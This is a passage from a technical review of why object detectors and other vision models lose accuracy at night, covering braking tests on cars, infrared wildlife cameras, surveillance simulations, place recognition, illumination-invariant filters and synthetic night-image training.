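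The non-daytime test set also included images taken at dawn or dusk. Its 4,742 images match the number of official BDD100K validation images tagged as night, dawn or dusk, or undefined, and about 16% of those are from dawn or dusk. In a separate test, moving from New York to California lowered accuracy by only one point. Koh and colleagues concluded that harder tasks such as detection are better for measuring the effects of such changes.

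### Production cars

Cars that brake automatically for pedestrians are a practical test of night vision, but they provide little evidence about what vision models learn about shape. The manufacturers' training data are not public and may well include night images. Many of the systems also combine a camera with radar, and the decision to brake depends on other software as well as the detector.

*Effects of automatic emergency braking systems on pedestrian crash risk* (Cicchino, 2022) examines police-reported crashes involving cars with and without automatic emergency braking. Cicchino works for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US organisation that tests and rates cars. Cars with the systems had 27% fewer pedestrian crashes overall, but there was no difference at night on roads without street lights, according to IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes — but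 not in the dark* (2022). The Children's Hospital of Philadelphia's summary of the study gives reductions of 32% in daylight and 33% under artificial light.

The systems worked about as well under street lamps as in daylight, even though the lamps change the colour of objects and hide some of their texture. This suggests that low light matters more than these changes. But speed may also play a part, because unlit roads may have faster traffic and the study found no benefit from the systems at 50 mph or more.

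Track tests avoid such differences by using the same dummy and manoeuvres. In the first IIHS night test, ambient light had to stay below 1 lux, roughly the light of a full moon. Engineers drove each car towards an adult dummy that was either crossing the road or walking along its edge. They made five runs at each speed with low beams and another five with high beams.

*Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (IIHS, 2022) reports that 19 of the 23 models rated had earned one of the top two ratings in the daytime test, but only 11 did so at night. IIHS based three of the night ratings on daytime results because those cars used only radar. The two tests also differed slightly, since only the daytime one included a child running out from behind parked cars.

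Most of the seven cars with the second-highest night rating avoided the dummy at the lower speeds with high beams, but struggled with low beams. The dummy had the same shape in both cases, so the extra light must have made the difference. That light would have made the outline clearer, revealed more texture and brought the image closer to daytime brightness, so the result doesn't show which cue the systems needed.

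In *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, Kidd and Spivey (2024) drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards a pedestrian dummy crossing the road. The dummy wore black, white, black with a reflective jacket, or black with reflective strips placed to show the movement of the limbs. Lamps provided 0, 10 or 20 lux at the crossing. The Honda CR-V hit the dummy in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%.

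With low beams and no road lighting, the Mazda slowed by 30% for the dummy in black, compared with 68% with high beams. Neither the Mazda nor the Honda slowed at all for the dummy with reflective strips. The strips reflect more light to the camera than black cloth does, so a simple shortage of light can't explain this failure. Kidd, quoted in Safety + Health Magazine, says that such strips help drivers recognise a moving person but probably confused the cars' sensors.

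The result is consistent with more than one account of what the systems had learned. A system that relied on the usual appearance of clothing might not recognise a pattern of bright bars as a person. A system that relied on shape might also fail, because the bars form contours that are much brighter than the edges of the body. The camera might also have reduced its exposure in response to the strips, leaving the rest of the dummy darker.

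The Honda had these failures even though it had earned the second-highest rating in the earlier night test, according to IIHS's *High-visibility clothing may thwart pedestrian crash prevention sensors*. A good result with one set of clothes therefore doesn't guarantee a good result with another. Likewise, a good benchmark score averaged over many pedestrians doesn't guarantee good results for pedestrians in particular clothes.

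Some newer cars appear to do better. IIHS's *Four more models take home Top Safety Pick+ awards* (2026) reports that the redesigned 2026 Mazda CX-5 earned the top rating in the current pedestrian test, which combines day and night results. According to Jalopnik's *Tesla Cybertruck, Volkswagen ID Buzz, Ford F-150 Lightning, And More New EVs*, the only daylight scenario is a child running into the road, so most of the test takes place in the dark. Outsiders don't know how Mazda changed the cameras, headlights, software and training images, so they can't tell whether the new system recognises pedestrians by different cues or just gets a clearer picture of them.

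## Wildlife cameras, surveillance and place recognition

Street lamps and headlights leave some colour in a night image, so a detector that works on a lit street may still be using colour. Infrared wildlife cameras provide a stricter test of whether a model needs colour, because their night images contain none. But the cameras' infrared lamps light nearby animals well enough to show much of their coat pattern, so accuracy on these images can come from texture as well as shape.

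The lamp's light weakens with the square of the distance. An animal 15 metres away receives a ninth of the light it would receive at 5 metres, and it appears a third as tall. If the camera collects 900 photons per pixel from the nearer animal, it collects about 100 from the farther one. At 100 photons, the 5% texture contrast in the earlier example was half as strong as the noise. Animals that appear small in infrared images therefore also tend to be dim, so an average score mixes the effects of size and darkness.

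### Deer in colour and in infrared

*SATOYAMACT* (Inoshita, Hisayama and colleagues, 2026) tests animal recognition from colour to infrared images and from infrared to colour. Its 12,642 images show animals from three regions of Japan where deer, wild boar and macaques damage crops, and about 76% are infrared. The researchers ran a general animal detector on photographs and video frames and cut out each animal it found with at least 50% confidence. Ecologists then checked every species label.

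The researchers looked only at sika deer so that differences between species would not affect the comparison. A model trained on daytime colour images recognised 63% of the deer in infrared images, while one trained on infrared images recognised 75% of the deer in daytime colour images.

Missing information probably explains little of the shortfall at night. The animal detector had already found every deer in the test, and the ecologists put animals they couldn't identify in a separate "unknown" class. Infrared images were somewhat harder for people to label too. Two experts independently labelled 1,000 images from the videos. Their agreement beyond chance was 0.65 for infrared images and 0.72 for colour, where 1 is perfect agreement. In 50 of their 223 disagreements, one expert chose "unknown" and the other chose sika deer.

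The deer results look like the opposite of those on BDD100K, where night-trained detectors lost more by day than day-trained detectors lost at night. But the road figures are gaps, each measured against a detector trained for the test conditions, and Inoshita and colleagues give no such reference for deer. Suppose that a day-trained model recognised 95% of deer by day and an infrared-trained model recognised 80% at night. The transfer gap would be 80 − 63 = 17 points and the reverse gap 95 − 75 = 20 points, so the asymmetry would run the same way as on the roads. (The 95% and 80% are invented.)

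If infrared training does transfer better, it may be because the model had more infrared images to learn from. The dataset has three infrared images for every colour image, and the study doesn't report how many of each it used in this test. A model can also raise its recall by answering "deer" too often. Sika deer make up 45% of the dataset, and in another test a model labelled some hares, boar and raccoon dogs as deer with 97% to 99% confidence. Precision figures would show whether similar errors occurred here.

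Colour could also cause the asymmetry. A model trained on infrared images can't learn to use colour, so it may lose little accuracy when tested on colour images. A day-trained model may rely on the contrast between a brown coat and green leaves, which is missing from infrared images. On roads, some colour remains at night, and a night-trained detector may also depend on vehicle lamps.

This explanation could be tested by running the day-trained model on greyscale copies of the daytime images. If it recognised deer as poorly in these as in infrared images, the missing colour would account for most of its drop in performance. If it did well, the way fur reflects infrared light or the unfamiliar brightness of the infrared images would be a more likely cause.

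In another test on the same dataset, a change in content can easily be mistaken for an effect of colour. The researchers measured how well models could distinguish rare species, which were absent from training, from five familiar ones. The score is the probability that a model rates a random unfamiliar animal as more unusual than a random familiar one, so 0.5 is chance. A simple method based on each animal's similarity to typical familiar animals scored 0.69 on all images and 0.59 on infrared images alone.

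Inoshita and colleagues attribute the fall to the absence of colour. But when they removed birds from the full set, the same method's score fell even further, to 0.55. Birds are easy to tell from mammals and are mostly active by day, so an infrared test probably leaves out many of them. The best method scored 0.955 on all images and 0.946 on infrared ones, so it hardly needed colour, though it was not trained only on daytime images.

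Location can affect accuracy as much as light does. Models trained on two of the regions and tested on the third did worst in Wakayama, where they were 16 to 27 points less accurate than the average for the other two regions. Even within Wakayama, a simple classifier's accuracy ranged from 47% at a camera in a field to 66% at one in broadleaf woodland. Inoshita and colleagues cite *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (2018), an early paper in which Beery, Van Horn and Perona found that accuracy falls substantially at camera sites absent from training. If a study's day and night images come from different sites, researchers could easily mistake an effect of location for an effect of darkness.

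### Distant wolves that drop out at night

A fixed camera records the same place day and night, but the animals it records can differ. In *ShadowWolf*, the cameras stood on the fences of wolf enclosures at two German wildlife parks. The detector found 51% of the labelled wolves by day and 73% at night, and its precision rose from 89% by day to 97% at night. Its F1 score was 0.65 by day, 0.83 at night and 0.70 on all images.

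The researchers attribute the lower daytime scores to the distant wolves, which annotators could identify more easily because they saw each image as part of a sequence. At night, the camera's infrared lamp reaches only about 15 metres. Nobody could see or label a wolf beyond that, so the night test left out the animals that were hardest to identify.

Relatively few distant wolves could account for the whole difference. If the detector found 73% of nearby wolves by day, as it did at night, and none of the distant ones, the 560 wolves it found would mean that about 766 of the 1,098 wolves labelled by day were nearby and 332, or 30%, were distant. If it found a quarter of the distant wolves, about 46% of the wolves labelled by day would have to be distant.

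The study didn't break down the results by distance, but another of its experiments supports the explanation. The researchers added motion detection and votes from volunteers, and accepted boxes that overlapped the true ones by as little as 10%. Recall rose from 51% to 64% by day but stayed at 73% at night. The looser overlap rule should have helped at both times, so the difference suggests that the daytime images contained many more wolves that people could recognise but the detector could not. Some of these may have been close but only partly in view, since the detector also had trouble with wolves entering or leaving the picture.

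A fairer comparison would count only the daytime wolves within 15 metres, or use the height of each box as a rough guide to distance. It still wouldn't show what a day-trained model had learned, because the study doesn't report how many of the detector's 1,987 training images were taken at night. The higher night score could also mislead a farmer. The project aims to detect wolves near livestock fences and drive them away, but a wolf 20 metres from the camera at night doesn't count as a miss even though the system can't detect it.

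### People in simulated surveillance images

A simulator can change the light while keeping the distance fixed. In *SynDORBench*, Yee, Wang and colleagues (2026) rendered outdoor scenes that each contained one person, 5.4, 10.8 or 23 metres from a simulated security camera. At these distances, someone 1.7 metres tall would be about 320, 160 or 75 pixels high. The scenes were set in a desert, an open field and a wharf, with morning, noon, evening or midnight lighting.

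The researchers also made "night-vision" copies of the midnight images, using a program that brightened the dark renderings, balanced their colours, removed noise and increased local contrast. These copies are not infrared images.

They then asked 17 vision-language models, which answer written questions about images, whether a person was visible, and compared the answers with the output of YOLO11x, a conventional detector. Some people were impossible to make out at midnight, so human annotators judged whether the person could be seen in 2,000 images. The researchers trained a program on these judgements to label the rest, and it was about 90% accurate. If a person is labelled as impossible to make out, the correct answer is "no", so a model doesn't lose marks for information missing from the image.

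This rule makes the accuracy figures hard to compare across distances. The published scores imply that "no" was correct for about 7% of night images at 5.4 metres and 33% at 23 metres, so a model that often answers "no" gains accuracy as the person moves away. The table instead shows the percentage of discernible people that each model found. The daytime figures are the published accuracies, since "yes" was always correct by day. The night figures are approximate, calculated from each model's accuracy and F1 score.

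| Model | Day, 5.4 m | Day, 10.8 m | Day, 23 m | Night, 5.4 m | Night, 10.8 m | Night, 23 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLO11x | 95 | 85 | 53 | 60 | 46 | 21 |
| GPT-4o mini | 99 | 96 | 74 | 67 | 57 | 41 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 100 | 100 | 94 | 80 | 76 | 64 |
| Gemma 3n E2B | 100 | 100 | 99 | 74 | 72 | 70 |

YOLO11x scored between 32 and 39 points lower at night than by day at every distance, and at 23 metres it found only about a fifth of the discernible people at night. GPT-4o mini's scores fell by about as much, but from a higher starting point. Gemma 3n's scores fell slightly less and hardly varied with distance. Its published night accuracy rises with distance, from 75% to 79%, because "no" is the correct answer more often at longer distances.

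Yee and colleagues suggest that vision-language models cope better because they can draw on context and general knowledge. The detector's settings may also have contributed. Judging by its scores, YOLO11x raised almost no false alarms at night, so a lower confidence threshold might have found more people while adding few false alarms. Some language models, by contrast, tended to answer "yes" too often. Gemma 3 4B was 93% accurate at night at the shortest distance, but it answered "yes" to nearly every image, and its F1 score, averaged over "yes" and "no", was only 51%.

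YOLO11x missed about 40% of the nearest people at night, even though they were large in the image and labelled as visible to a human. This high miss rate fits the earlier prediction for reliance on texture better than the one for reliance on local shape, but shifted activations could also explain it.

Night-vision processing helps distinguish these explanations because it restores much of the brightness without adding information. It barely helped YOLO11x, which found 61%, 48% and 26% of discernible people at the three distances. Low brightness alone doesn't seem to explain its failures, although noise removal may have smoothed away detail that the model needed. Gemma 3n improved to 86%, 81% and 85%, so the dark images must have contained information that it couldn't use before processing. Qwen2.5-VL became about four points less accurate.

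These results depend on the visibility labels. "No" seems to have been the correct answer equally often for the dark images and their processed copies, which suggests that both versions shared the same labels. Some people may therefore be labelled discernible in a dark image even though a human could see them only after processing. That would make the night figures in the table too low.

### Cameras that record only changes

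An event camera's sensor avoids much of the brightness problem. Each pixel independently sends a signal, called an event, when the light reaching it rises or falls by a fixed proportion. Uniform dimming doesn't change the ratios of brightness within a scene, so the edge of a moving car should trigger about the same events in light a hundred times weaker. The sensor also works across a much wider range of brightness than an ordinary camera.

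A detector that uses only events can't rely on colour or on an object's steady brightness, but it can still use texture, because moving surface patterns also trigger events. In *Learning to Detect Objects with a 1 Megapixel Event Camera*, Perot, de Tournemire and colleagues (2020) trained such a detector for cars, pedestrians and two-wheelers. They gave the network a memory because an object that stops moving relative to the camera stops producing events. The detector was as accurate as detectors that use ordinary images.

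Perot and colleagues recorded more than 14 hours of driving, all by day, so accuracy on these recordings doesn't measure how well the detector works at night. To label the objects, they ran a commercial detector on video from an ordinary camera mounted beside the event camera and transferred its boxes. This method would work less well in the dark because the commercial detector would miss objects. An event camera responds to proportional changes in brightness, but at night it is still affected by sensor noise and by flickering lamps that trigger events when nothing is moving.

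### Recognising the same place

Place recognition is the task of deciding whether two images show the same location. It depends more on the details that distinguish one building from another than on the features buildings share. Because buildings don't move, matched day and night photographs of them are much easier to collect than matched photographs of animals or cars.

Jenicek and Chum (2019), in *No Fear of the Dark*, used 1,125 phone photographs from 125 locations in Tokyo. At each location, the photographer took pictures in three directions by day, at sunset and at night. A network converts each photograph into a list of 512 numbers, called a descriptor, and the system ranks the other photographs by how similar their descriptors are to that one. The score is again mAP, which in this task is high when photographs of the right place come first. The standard network had trained mostly on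 pairs of daytime photographs, with an occasional pair taken at night.

The table shows how well each version found photographs taken in different light. A quarter of the training data for the second and fourth versions came from a new collection of matched day and night images.

| Version | Day photo to sunset | Day photo to night | Night photo to day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard network | 95.7 | 62.0 | 67.3 |
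| With day-night training pairs | 96.5 | 67.6 | 74.8 |
| With an added edge descriptor | 97.2 | 73.5 | 74.9 |
| With day-night pairs and local contrast adjustment | 96.5 | 72.5 | 81.3 |

The standard network scored 34 points lower when matching day photographs to night photographs than when matching them to sunset photographs. The places and viewing directions were the same, so differences in content can explain little of this loss. Finding a daytime match for a night photograph was easier than finding a night match for a daytime photograph, perhaps because night photographs of different places look more alike.

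The edge descriptor comes from EdgeMAC, a network that receives only the edges in an image. On its own, EdgeMAC scored 75.9 on all the Tokyo photographs, close to the standard network's 79.4. On the ordinary Oxford and Paris landmark benchmarks, it scored only 17.3 and 43.5, compared with the standard network's 60.9 and 69.3. Edges therefore seem almost enough to recognise a place from the same viewpoint in different light, but much less useful when viewpoint and scale vary.

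Adding the edge descriptor to the standard one raised the day-to-night score by 11.5 points, which suggests that the standard network was not fully using the contours. But the combined descriptor was twice as long. When Jenicek and Chum shortened it to 512 numbers, its score on all the Tokyo photographs fell from 85.4 to 81.1, only 1.7 points above the standard network. Much of the improvement therefore depended on the extra length.

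Local contrast adjustment strengthens faint detail separately in each part of the image. Without the new day-night pairs, it raised the overall Tokyo score from 79.4 to 84.1, slightly more than the pairs alone did (83.5). Using both raised the score to 87.0. Many night photographs must therefore have contained useful detail that was too faint for a network trained mostly on daytime images. The adjustment strengthens both contours and texture, so these results don't show which of them the network needed. For place recognition, Lengyel and colleagues instead used filters designed to ignore changes in the colour of the light.

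A robot following a known route must work out its exact position as well as recognise the place. In *What to Learn*, Chen, Xu and colleagues (2023) used images from a robot that had repeated a path at the University of Toronto every hour for 30 hours. They matched one daytime run to nine night runs. Their network picks a distinctive point in each small square of the daytime image, describes it with 960 numbers and searches for the corresponding point in the night image. Stereo images supply the distance to each point. The program discards matches that don't fit a single position of the robot and calculates the position from the rest, so it can succeed even if darkness ruins many of the matches.

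All the systems in the study were trained on day-night pairs, so the results don't show how a matcher trained only on daytime images would perform. The 4,000 test pairs also came from the same path as the 20,000 training pairs, which may have made the task easier.

Chen and colleagues also trained a second network to make the night images look like day. When they trained it for appearance alone, the robot's position errors were significantly larger than with the unaltered night images. When they also trained it for accurate matching, the errors were smaller than with the unaltered images. The conversion therefore had to preserve the small local details needed for matching, as well as produce a convincing daytime appearance. The researchers note that earlier image converters also failed to preserve all the texture useful for matching.

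## Changing the training images or the input, and what that reveals

Researchers can also investigate why a model loses accuracy at night by correcting one possible cause and checking whether accuracy recovers. If training on noisy day images improves the model's accuracy at night, noise was probably part of the problem. If converting every image to greyscale improves it, colour was probably causing errors. Brightening the night images from the DarkDriving test field was a correction of this kind, although the enhancer may have filled in cars based on its own training images.

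This reasoning has limits, because one repair can act on several causes. Adding noise to the training images makes a model more tolerant of noise, but it also hides fine texture, so the model has to learn more from contours. It also makes the training images more varied, which tends to help with unfamiliar images of any kind. A failed repair is just as hard to interpret, because artificially darkened images may be so unlike real night images that training on them makes the model worse, even if darkness caused the original drop in performance. Many of the most successful methods also learn from unlabelled real night images, so they can pick up anything those images contain, including headlight glare and the typical layout of a street at night.

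### An edge filter that cancels the strength of the light

Lengyel and colleagues built their repair into the first layer of the network and trained the network only on daytime images. For a matte surface, the reflection model they started from reduces to light multiplied by reflectivity. If a lamp of strength i lights a small area evenly, then E = i · R, and any change in R from one point to the next produces a change in E that is i times as large. Dividing that change by the local intensity cancels the lamp:

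W = (change in E) / E = (i · change in R) / (i · R) = (change in R) / R

Suppose a car door has a brightness of 100 by day and 10 at night, and the wall behind it has a brightness of 150 by day and 15 at night. The difference between them falls from 50 to 5, so an ordinary edge filter responds a tenth as strongly at night. The difference divided by the average brightness of the two surfaces is 0.4 in both cases.

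The full filter calculates brightness and two measures of colour from the red, green and blue channels. It measures how fast each one changes across and down the image, divides by the local brightness, and combines the results into a single edge map. The layer then takes the logarithm of the map and rescales it so that every image has the same average and spread. The rest of the network receives only this map, so it can't distinguish a red car from a blue one, although the border between a red patch and a blue patch still appears.

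Before measuring these changes, the layer smooths the image over a width of 2^s pixels, and training adjusts s along with the network's other weights. Day images contain little noise, so daytime training doesn't push s towards a width that suits night images. Dividing by a very low brightness also magnifies the noise in dark areas. The cancellation fails wherever the lighting changes sharply, so the edge of a shadow or a headlight beam remains in the map.

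To test the filter in isolation, the researchers rendered objects from ShapeNet, a library of 3D models, under lights of different strengths and colours. An ordinary network trained on normally lit objects became less accurate as the lighting moved further from its training conditions, while networks with the filters were more stable. W also reduced the shift in activations that the researchers had found in ordinary networks, so the filter corrects the cause of error it was designed to address.

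### What the filter recovers on photographs

Real night photographs combine that cause with the others. Lengyel and colleagues assembled CODaN (Common Objects Day and Night), a dataset of day and night photographs covering ten classes of everyday objects. An ordinary network trained on the day photographs was 80.39% accurate by day and 48.31% at night, a drop of 32.08 points. The table shows how much of that drop each change recovered.

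| Version of the network | Night accuracy | Points recovered | Share of the drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary colour input | 48.31 | – | – |
| Plain edges | 49.95 | 1.64 | 5% |
| Greyscale input | 51.37 | 3.06 | 10% |
| Colour input, activation averages recomputed on test images | 55.55 | 7.24 | 23% |
| W | 59.67 | 11.36 | 35% |

The greyscale network scored only 3 points higher at night than the colour one, which suggests that misleading colour was a minor problem for these broad classes. This is a net figure, since the greyscale network also lost any colour information that was still useful at night.

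Plain edges and W both give the network an edge map, but only W divides by local brightness, and that division accounts for 9.7 points. W's advantage must come mostly from correcting for uneven light, which leaves the edges in dark parts of a picture much fainter than those under a lamp. An overall change in brightness can't explain it, because if a whole image is ten times darker, every value in the plain edge map shrinks by the same factor and the layer's final rescaling undoes the change. Jenicek and Chum's local contrast adjustment, which helped with place recognition at night, also corrects for uneven light.

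Like that adjustment, W strengthens both texture and contours, so the recovered accuracy could depend on either. But the table shows that giving a network only edges doesn't make it robust at night. The plain version was hardly better than the ordinary network, even though an edge map contains the contours of every object the camera recorded.

Recomputing the activation averages recovered less than W did, even though it used batches of night test images and W used none. The same averages apply to the whole picture, so they can't correct a dark pavement and a bright shop front separately.

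About two thirds of the original drop remained with W. Some of this may be due to differences in content, because CODaN's day and night photographs come from different collections. There is no night-trained model for reference, so the size of this effect is unknown. Comparisons between versions are more reliable because every version classified the same night photographs.

W also improved segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel) on night-time street scenes. On the Tokyo photographs used to test place recognition, it raised mAP from 85.0 to 88.3. That score covers searches between day, sunset and night photographs, so the benefit for day-night searches alone is unclear.

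### Stylised training has not had the same test

Training on stylised images, in which texture no longer indicates the class, would be a more direct test. None of the night studies described here included such training, and none measured shape bias and night accuracy in the same models. The corruption tests by Geirhos and colleagues can't replace such a study, because stylised training helped with some night-like changes and hurt with others.

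Researchers could test whether reliance on texture causes the night-time loss by training the same detector on three sets of images: ordinary day images, a mixture of ordinary and stylised images, and a mixture of ordinary images and copies altered in some way that preserves texture. The two mixtures would have to be the same size, since greater variety alone can help. Researchers would then measure each detector's reliance on texture by day and its transfer gap at night. If the stylised mixture reduced both and the other mixture reduced neither, reliance on texture would be a likely cause of the loss. If the stylised mixture reduced only the transfer gap, the training would probably be helping in some other way.

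### Teaching a detector to ignore illumination

Du, Shi and Deng (2023), in *Boosting Object Detection with Zero-Shot Day-Night Domain Adaptation*, also trained without real night images, using artificially darkened ones instead. Their method, DAI-Net, treats an image as the reflectance of the surfaces in the scene multiplied by the illumination. A program makes a dark copy of each well-lit training image, and a separate network estimates the reflectance and illumination of both images.

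A small decoder attached to the detector's early layers is then trained to reproduce the reflectance from their output, which pushes those layers to carry information that doesn't depend on the light. Training also penalises differences between the early features of the well-lit image and those of its dark copy. The method also combines each image's reflectance estimate with the other image's illumination, splits the results into reflectance and illumination again, and penalises any change in reflectance. The decoder isn't used after training, so the detector runs as before.

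The researchers trained face detectors on WIDER FACE, a large collection of well-lit photographs, and tested them on DARK FACE, a low-light collection.

| Face detector | mAP on DARK FACE |
|---|---|
| Ordinary, trained on well-lit images | 16.1 |
| With the filter by Lengyel and colleagues | 18.4 |
| Similarity Min-Max | 25.7 |
| DAI-Net | 28.0 |
| Ordinary, fine-tuned on dark images | 46.0 |
| DAI-Net, fine-tuned on dark images | 52.9 |

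*Similarity Min-Max* (Luo, 2023) takes a related approach. It darkens training images to change the network's features as much as possible, then trains the network to produce similar features for the dark and original images. Both methods helped much more than the edge filter, which recovered 2.3 points here.

DAI-Net recovered 11.9 of the 29.9 points that separate the ordinary detector from the same detector fine-tuned on dark images. Its training did not favour shape over texture. Reflectance includes a surface's grain and colour as well as its outline, so a detector that learns to extract reflectance can still rely on any of the three. Better accuracy in the dark after such training is therefore evidence that changes in illumination caused some of the loss, but not that the detector now recognises faces by their shape.

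As with the Indian traffic signs, some of the 29.9 points probably come from the change of dataset, because fine-tuning on DARK FACE also teaches a detector about that dataset's cameras, scenes and typical face sizes.

Du and colleagues also found that training a detector directly on the synthetic dark images gave much worse results than training it on well-lit images, although the same kind of image helped when used in another method. If they had tried only direct training, they might have concluded that preparing a detector for darkness was pointless.

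### Adding darkness, noise and flare one at a time

In *Debiased Teacher for Day-to-Night Domain Adaptive Object Detection*, Cui, Li and colleagues added night-time effects to day images step by step. Their method uses two copies of a Faster R-CNN detector, called the teacher and the student. The teacher predicts boxes for unlabelled night images, and the student trains on those predictions and on labelled day images. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's.

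To make a day image look like night, a program multiplies its brightness by a random factor between 0.01 and 1, with values near 0.1 the most likely. It converts the result to raw sensor data, adds shot noise and read noise, and converts it back. Finally, it adds one of 7,000 simulated lens flares. The table gives mean AP50 on night images from BDD100K, the simulated SHIFT dataset, and TDND, a driving dataset that includes heavy rain and snow.

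| Training | BDD100K | SHIFT | TDND |
|---|---|---|---|
| Day-trained, no adaptation | 41.1 | 41.6 | 30.2 |
| Baseline for adaptation | 45.8 | 47.6 | 34.5 |
| With darkening | 46.6 | 49.1 | 35.8 |
| With darkening and noise | 48.2 | 50.0 | 37.1 |
| With darkening, noise and flare | 48.9 | 50.2 | 38.7 |
| Complete method | 50.9 | 52.8 | 46.7 |
| Night-trained | 46.2 | 47.0 | 38.2 |

On SHIFT, whose night images lack sensor noise and glare, darkening added 1.5 points and flare only 0.2. On BDD100K's real night images, darkening added 0.8, noise 1.6 and flare 0.7. Each effect tended to help most where the night images contained it, as expected if darkness, noise and glare each caused part of the loss.

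Noise is the exception. Adding it in training raised the score on SHIFT by 0.9 points, even though SHIFT's images have no noise. It may have helped by hiding fine texture during training, which would force the detector to use contours, or by making the images more varied. The study doesn't report repeated runs, so a difference this small could also be due to chance. The researchers also added the effects in only one order, and each effect might contribute a different amount in another order.

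Another part of the method cuts objects out of one image and pastes them into another. Without this step, the detector scored 49.5 on BDD100K. Pasting objects between real night images and artificially darkened ones raised the score to 50.9, but using unaltered day images instead lowered it to 48.1. On TDND, the corresponding scores were 43.4, 46.7 and 41.7. Darkening the daytime cut-outs doesn't change their outlines, so the appearance of the training objects clearly mattered. But a sunlit car pasted into a dark street is a conspicuous bright patch, and the detector may have learned to find the patch instead of the car, so the lower scores don't show that it ignored outlines.

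The complete method beat the night-trained detector on all three datasets, but its BDD100K score is an average over classes with very different results. On motorcycles it scored 45.7, above both the day-trained detector (32.8) and the night-trained one (36.0). On cars it scored 63.2, below both the day-trained detector (66.6) and the night-trained one (73.6). The method deliberately pastes rare classes more often, so some of its advantage probably comes from training on more motorcycles and bicycles rather than from handling darkness better.

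NightAug, a set of image alterations developed by Kennerley and colleagues, contributed less. It randomly changes the brightness, contrast and gamma (which controls how dark the middle tones are) of day images, and adds blur, noise and glare. At each step it may leave random rectangles of the image unaltered, to imitate uneven street lighting. Adding NightAug to their student-teacher method raised the score on BDD100K from 45.2 to 45.8. On the stricter average, the score for small objects rose from 8.2 to 8.6, while medium objects stayed at 25.7 and large ones fell from 42.9 to 42.2. This pattern makes sense because glare and noise easily obscure small objects, but the changes are slight.

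Most of the improvement over the day-trained detector's 41.1 came from unlabelled night images, but whether they helped depended on the training method. A basic student-teacher detector scored 31.7, because the student was trained on the teacher's mistakes and passed them back to the teacher. Having the teacher re-evaluate the regions proposed by the student, and giving uncertain predictions less weight, raised the score to 45.2.

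Kennerley and colleagues also tried to make the detector's features similar by day and at night. They added a classifier to distinguish day features from night ones, and trained the detector to make that classifier fail. The night score fell from 46.4 to 44.5. They suspect that this suppressed features specific to the night, which could include lit tail lights. If so, features common to day and night, such as object shapes, were not enough for the best night score. But training against a classifier can also discard useful information by accident, so the result doesn't show which features the detector lost.

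Neither study reports how these alterations affect a detector that never trains on real night images. The benefits in the table are in addition to those from adaptation, and might be larger or smaller for a model trained only on daytime images.

### Synthetic nights for pedestrian detectors

An image translator changes the appearance of a whole scene at once, ideally keeping every object in place and altering only what night would alter. If training on translated day images worked as well as training on real night images, the day-trained detector must have lacked experience of how things look at night, not of the objects and streets found there. However, training on Čech's CycleGAN images produced a worse night-time detector than training on unaltered day images.

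*Mitigating Illumination-Induced Domain Shift in Night-Time Pedestrian Detection for Intelligent Vehicles* comes closer. The researchers adapted SDXL-Turbo, a fast image generator, to turn day images from EuroCity Persons, a pedestrian dataset from 31 European cities, into night images. Training penalises the generator if another network can tell its output from real night images, or if the relationships between patches of the picture change. It also penalises the generator if a fixed pedestrian detector can no longer find the people in their original boxes, or if the generator alters an image that was already taken at night.

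They then fine-tuned two day-trained detectors, Pedestron (a pedestrian detector) and a recent YOLO model, on the results. The table shows log-average miss rates as percentages, so lower is better.

| Images used for fine-tuning | Tested | Pedestron | YOLO |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | By day | 14 | 15 |
| None | At night | 20 | 19 |
| Translated by InstructPix2Pix | At night | 37 | 29 |
| Translated by CycleGAN-Turbo | At night | 21 | 21 |
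| Translated by the researchers' method | At night | 16 | 18 |
| The same, plus 5% as many real night images | At night | 15 | 17 |
| The same, plus 20% as many real night images | At night | 14 | – |
| 4,000 real night images | At night | 14 | 16 |

Fine-tuning on real night images brought Pedestron back to its daytime miss rate, so missing information in the images can't explain much of why it originally did worse at night. The fine-tuned model is a stronger reference than the night-trained detectors in the BDD100K comparisons because it had already trained on day images. Training on the synthetic images alone closed four points of the six-point gap between the day-trained Pedestron and this reference, but only one point of YOLO's three-point gap.

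Some of the improvement may have come from new scenes rather than from the night-time appearance. The 4,266 translated images came from the daytime validation set, so their streets and pedestrians were new to the detectors. Fine-tuning on the same images without translating them would show how much the new scenes contributed. The poor results with the other translators show that new scenes don't guarantee an improvement, but they don't rule out a benefit, because distortions in the translated images could have cancelled it out.

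The generator trained on unlabelled night images from EuroCity Persons as well as daytime images, and it may have passed on details of how that dataset's streets and camera images look at night. The synthetic images are therefore a way to give a day-trained detector information about night scenes, much as the student-teacher methods do.

Looking like night was not enough to make an image useful for training. The researchers measured realism as the distance between sets of images, calculated from a trained YOLO detector's features. Unaltered day images were 34.8 units from the real night images. Images from InstructPix2Pix were slightly closer, at 31.8, but detectors trained on them were by far the worst. Resolution may be partly responsible, because InstructPix2Pix shrank the images from 1,920 by 1,024 pixels to 576 by 320. A pedestrian 100 pixels tall would shrink to about 31 pixels and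 lose much of the fine detail in its outline.

Small changes to the translator also affected the results. Removing the penalty for altering images that were already dark raised YOLO's miss rate from 18% to 21.9%, which was worse than the 19% it had without any synthetic images. Removing the penalty changed Pedestron's miss rate by only one point.

### When translation invents lamps

Translators can also do harm by adding objects. *Bridging Day and Night* (Li, Tan and Tan, 2026) examines images in which the translator added headlights, tail lights and traffic signals where the day image had none. Coloured lights make a picture look more like night, so ordinary training rewards the translator for adding them. But the labels come from the day image, so the added lights have no boxes, and a detector treats everything outside the boxes as background. An added red signal therefore trains the detector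 to treat red signals at night as background.

The researchers trained Faster R-CNN detectors on BDD100K's day images and translated copies of those images, then tested the detectors on real night images. The table gives average precision over the stricter range of overlap thresholds. The scores are low partly because the images were only 512 pixels square.

| Training images | All classes | Cars | Traffic lights |
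|---|---|---|---|
| Day only | 13.75 | 25.21 | 8.28 |
| Day and DDIB translations | 10.67 | 20.40 | 3.80 |
| Day and CycleGAN translations | 13.16 | 26.08 | 4.60 |
| Day and MGUIT translations | 15.08 | 27.48 | 6.18 |
| Day and translations by Li and colleagues | 17.40 | 30.01 | 8.55 |
| Night only | 17.86 | 32.59 | 11.93 |

Detectors trained on images from five of the ten earlier translators in the study were worse overall than the day-trained detector, and all ten translators made traffic lights harder to detect. Most of the ten still improved the score for cars. A single average would hide these opposite effects.

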